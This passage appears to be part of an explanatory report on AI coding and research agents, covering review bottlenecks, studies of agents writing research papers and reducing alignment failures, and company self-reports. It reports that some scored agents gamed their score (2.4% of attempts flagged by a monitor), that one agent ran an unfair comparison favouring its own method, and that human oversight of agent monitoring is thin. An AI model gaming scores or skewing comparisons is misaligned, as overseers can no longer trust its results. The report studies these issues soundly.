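In a separate analysis with OpenAI, Jellyfish found that bug fixes made up 9.5% of pull requests at the companies that used AI most, compared with a baseline of 7.5%. These companies may be creating more bugs, or using agents to clear old ones. Changes made purely to undo earlier ones did not rise comparably, which suggests serious failures weren't much more common.

In open-source projects, agents' code has also had more churn than human code, meaning that people or agents later rewrite or delete more of it. Churn can be a sign of poor code, but it also occurs in young projects that change quickly, and code that an agent can replace in minutes may not need to last. These findings don't measure the cost of maintaining agent-written code over several years, since agents have been in wide use for less than two.

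### Whether better agents will remove the bottleneck

In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, output depends heavily on how much AI-written work a person can check in an hour. If agents made so few mistakes that nobody needed to check their code, review would stop limiting output. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton expect much of this bottleneck to shrink over time if code quality improves, although their data didn't yet show that happening.

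AI could do much more of the reviewing. About 80% of the companies in the data had an AI review tool by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments. The November edition also simulates the next five years. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341.4% by 2031. The simulation does not show which outcome is more likely.

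The case for a lasting human role starts with reviewers' knowledge of the code. In the same data, 82.8% of reviews came from somebody who already had that knowledge, so a company can't expand its review capacity just by hiring. Woodruff sees the bottleneck as a control that is working, since the number of changes rose by more than a third without a rise in reported bugs. That is a reasonable reading of the longer reviews and extra comments, but it doesn't justify the longer wait before a review begins, because waiting doesn't make a change safer.

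InfoQ (2026) describes a further argument, in which agreeing on what to build becomes the main work once code is cheap. Five people can share an understanding of the awkward cases in a way that fifteen usually can't. On this view, faster review would only expose the next limit. Interviews that Anthropic's economists held at 58 of its corporate customers fit this. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that when engineers ship more, the gains stall unless code review, sales and strategic decisions keep up. Even at Anthropic itself, agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

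Inc. Russia reports that companies produced more or better work in 55% of about 300 uses of AI. Other stages of the work limited the result in 6%, and checking used up the time saved in another 5%, so the interviews don't show that these limits cancel most of the benefit. However, many of the uses had nothing to do with software, everyone interviewed worked for an Anthropic customer, and most of the assessments rely on what they said rather than on financial accounts.

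The two views are probably right about different parts of the work. Checking that code does what somebody asked should keep getting easier, especially where a company has something reliable to check it against, such as last year's orders. Better code seems less likely to settle whether the shop should sell abroad or which mistakes it can tolerate, and it wouldn't give customers more hours to try new apps. If so, a larger share of the gain from agents will result in finished software than it does now, but not all of it.

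Until then, teams have to deal with more changes than they can read. *The final bottleneck* sets out two choices: restrict how much code comes in or speed up everything that follows. The open-source project Pi restricts incoming code by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. A company can similarly limit how many unreviewed changes each developer may have open, so that an agent doesn't start new work while earlier work is waiting for review.

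Speeding up review is more attractive but easier to get wrong. Smaller changes and better tests shorten the time to approval, but so does letting a model approve everything. Inc. Russia describes a company where staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking each application after automation had supposedly cut the job to two. The time alone isn't enough to tell whether they were wasting the extra minutes out of fear for their jobs or catching mistakes that the managers hadn't allowed for.

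The shop would have the same difficulty if it judged its agent by how quickly pull requests get merged. It could instead record how many planned changes reach customers each month, how many hours people spend on them from request to release, and how many need repair within six months. If complaints about lost discounts stop and the developers don't have to return to the code, the agent has saved the shop work, even if it opened only one pull request.

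## Can open-ended research be delegated in the same way?

The online shop can tell its discount bug is gone because customers pay the right price and stop complaining. Suppose its managers now want to predict which orders customers will return. Nobody knows the right answer yet, so there is nothing to test the work against. An agent could still do much of the research, but how well the shop can check the result depends on which decisions it leaves to the agent.

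| What the shop delegates | Example | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts for a code change | Where do we record returned orders? | Open the file or database table that the agent names |
| Running a specified experiment | Train these two prediction methods on last year's orders and report how often each is right about January's | Compare the code with the instructions and run it again |
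| Choosing the question, the method and the interpretation | How could we reduce returns? | Judge whether the question was worth asking, the comparison fair and the conclusion justified |

### An experiment that runs correctly and misleads

The shop already predicts returns with a simple method based on price and product type. An agent suggests a neural network instead and reports that the network correctly predicts 82% of January's orders, compared with 80% for the old method. The code has no bugs, and rerunning it gives the same two numbers. But the agent tried 40 settings for the network and kept the best, while it ran the old method only once.

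Measured accuracy depends partly on luck. Suppose that luck shifts each result independently, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that no setting of the network is actually better than the old method. The best result will still look better than the old method, and the apparent gain will grow as the agent tries more settings.

| Settings tried | Expected lead of the best one, from luck alone |
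|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 40 | 2.2 points |
| 150 | 2.6 points |

Luck could therefore explain the network's whole lead. A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts, then compare the best attempt from each on orders the agent hadn't used to choose them.

Someone who checked the code against the instructions would find nothing wrong unless the instructions said how many settings to try. To catch the problem, they would need enough experience to ask how much effort the agent had put into each method. Even if the network won a fair comparison, that wouldn't settle what the shop should do. If the network is mostly better at spotting customers who order three sizes and keep one, the shop may not be able to prevent those returns.

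### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make such choices themselves. They took a central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so an agent couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

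One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to detect that a model which makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers for the new data. (The shop would need such a detector if its customers' habits changed.)

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. The researchers stepped in to work around a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. The agents did the rest of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck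 on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. The first relied on traits that the agent seemed to have picked by hand and on a small set of training data with little justification. In the second, the agent tried a few warning signs from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such sign could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

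The personality agent had also made an unfair comparison. When it gave a competing method the same training budget, its paper's main claim no longer held. The agent deserves credit for running that test, but it had no better idea to replace the claim with. The researchers found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents abandoned them after small tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. A subagent reviewed the drafts 15 times and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they could have started again. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, which they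 had been told about.

The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, to check whether the first model or its harness had caused the poor result. This agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found real data in which conditions had changed, whereas the first agent had mostly created the changes artificially. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

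Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper one time in three, they would still fail twice in a row 44% of the time. The low scores make it less likely that these papers were close to acceptable. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report instead that they had found no answer. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

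### Ten problems with a score

The same model did far better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, and could read what the other four had found.

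The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving only the easy benchmarks. A method was also disqualified if the trained model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

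Scores rose for all ten behaviours. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model every time. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The behaviours became less common but didn't disappear. In a later comparison on sycophancy, the full set-up closed less than 30% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to suggest methods for seven of the behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

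Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing a score and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. As with the shop's network, the agents had many more chances of a lucky result. They also had very little to beat on three of the seven behaviours, where no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A fairer test would let people see their scores and revise their ideas repeatedly.

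Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results, across 30 runs with an idea and 30 without. That suggests experienced researchers had little to add to the search for a method. But people had already chosen which behaviours to reduce, how to measure them and what damage to rule out. Those choices mattered, because agents that trained against only one benchmark found methods that didn't work elsewhere.

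The agents could also see quickly from their scores when an idea had failed. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves whether their evidence was good enough, and they were bad at it. Some of the scored agents did try to game the score, and a monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had simply resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

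Much research on AI safety has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' work on hard-to-supervise questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model because it believed it had made the model safe.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research

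According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This figure doesn't show who decided what to build or which experiments to run.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it rates work from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI does everything without a person. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The person who sets the question and supervises the work may therefore still make the most important decisions,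 even when Claude "leads".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This corresponds to the second row of the shop's table. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write.

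Even on well-defined tasks, the agents often need help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention may be anything from a small correction to a rescue, but these successes can't be compared with METR's time horizons, which measure what agents complete alone. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

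OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The companies calculated all these figures from their own records, and no outsider seems to have published a check of any of them. One reason to want a check is that in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that a survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

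On 5 November, METR published its own assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The assessment is a subjective estimate about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR thought the public had to rely too heavily on its judgment. The assessment is better than having only the company's word, but readers can't use it to verify the 26%.

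### Mathematics that a computer can check

OpenAI's mathematical results show how much easier it is to delegate research when a computer can check the answer. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it released 722 of the model's manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they include solutions to hundreds of open questions. Nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

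If most of these results hold up, the failures in the two machine-learning papers can't mean that AI systems are incapable of original ideas. But the model didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking. It also had a clear standard to meet, because a proof only has to be correct, and correctness isn't enough to make a machine-learning paper worthwhile.

Some of the proofs come with a formal version in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, so a reader only has to confirm that this version states the right theorem. For the other proofs, an expert has to follow the whole argument. OpenAI says that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

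Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The withdrawals explain the lower number in the title. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, which leaves roughly 215 families without one. If each of these took a month to check, one specialist would need 18 years to check them all. The model used about as much computing power for an average result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

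Lean can't establish that a result is new or important, and it can only check what somebody has written in Lean. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The computer had therefore checked a different argument from the one mathematicians were struggling to understand.

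In late October, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. Checking a proof before publishing it seems sensible, although until then nobody else can look for mistakes. Mathematicians have also complained about receiving too much at once. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared a statement calling the release of more than 700 files a show of power rather than scholarship.

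### More experiments than people can judge

Agents could give researchers more time to think. OpenAI reports that fewer of its researchers now ask colleagues for help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding help sessions to work on other improvements. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent's model calls cost about $4. They suggest that people should choose and build the measures, let agents search for methods, and then refine the most promising ones.

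Agents may produce results faster than people can judge them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to track whether human oversight keeps pace, because existing benchmarks don't measure it. Human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One of the company's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

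An example shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose a researcher tests 20 ideas a year, 4 of which work. The experiments detect 80% of the ideas that work and give false positives for 5% of those that don't. With agents, the researcher can test 400 ideas a year, but only 20 of them work because the researcher was already testing the most promising ones.

| | 20 ideas | 400 ideas |
|---|---|---|
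| Good ideas found | 3.2 | 16 |
| Bad ideas approved | 0.8 | 19 |
| Share of approved ideas that work | 80% | 46% |

The researcher finds five times as many good ideas, but more than half of the apparent successes are now false. Agents can filter out most of the false ones by repeating the 35 apparently successful experiments on new data. About 13 good ideas and 1 bad one would pass again, so 93% of the remaining successes would be real.

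Repetition helps only when luck caused the error. If an agent gives its own method more training than the rival in every experiment, the method will keep winning on new data. Somebody has to notice that the comparison is unfair, and it isn't clear that this can be left to another agent. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.
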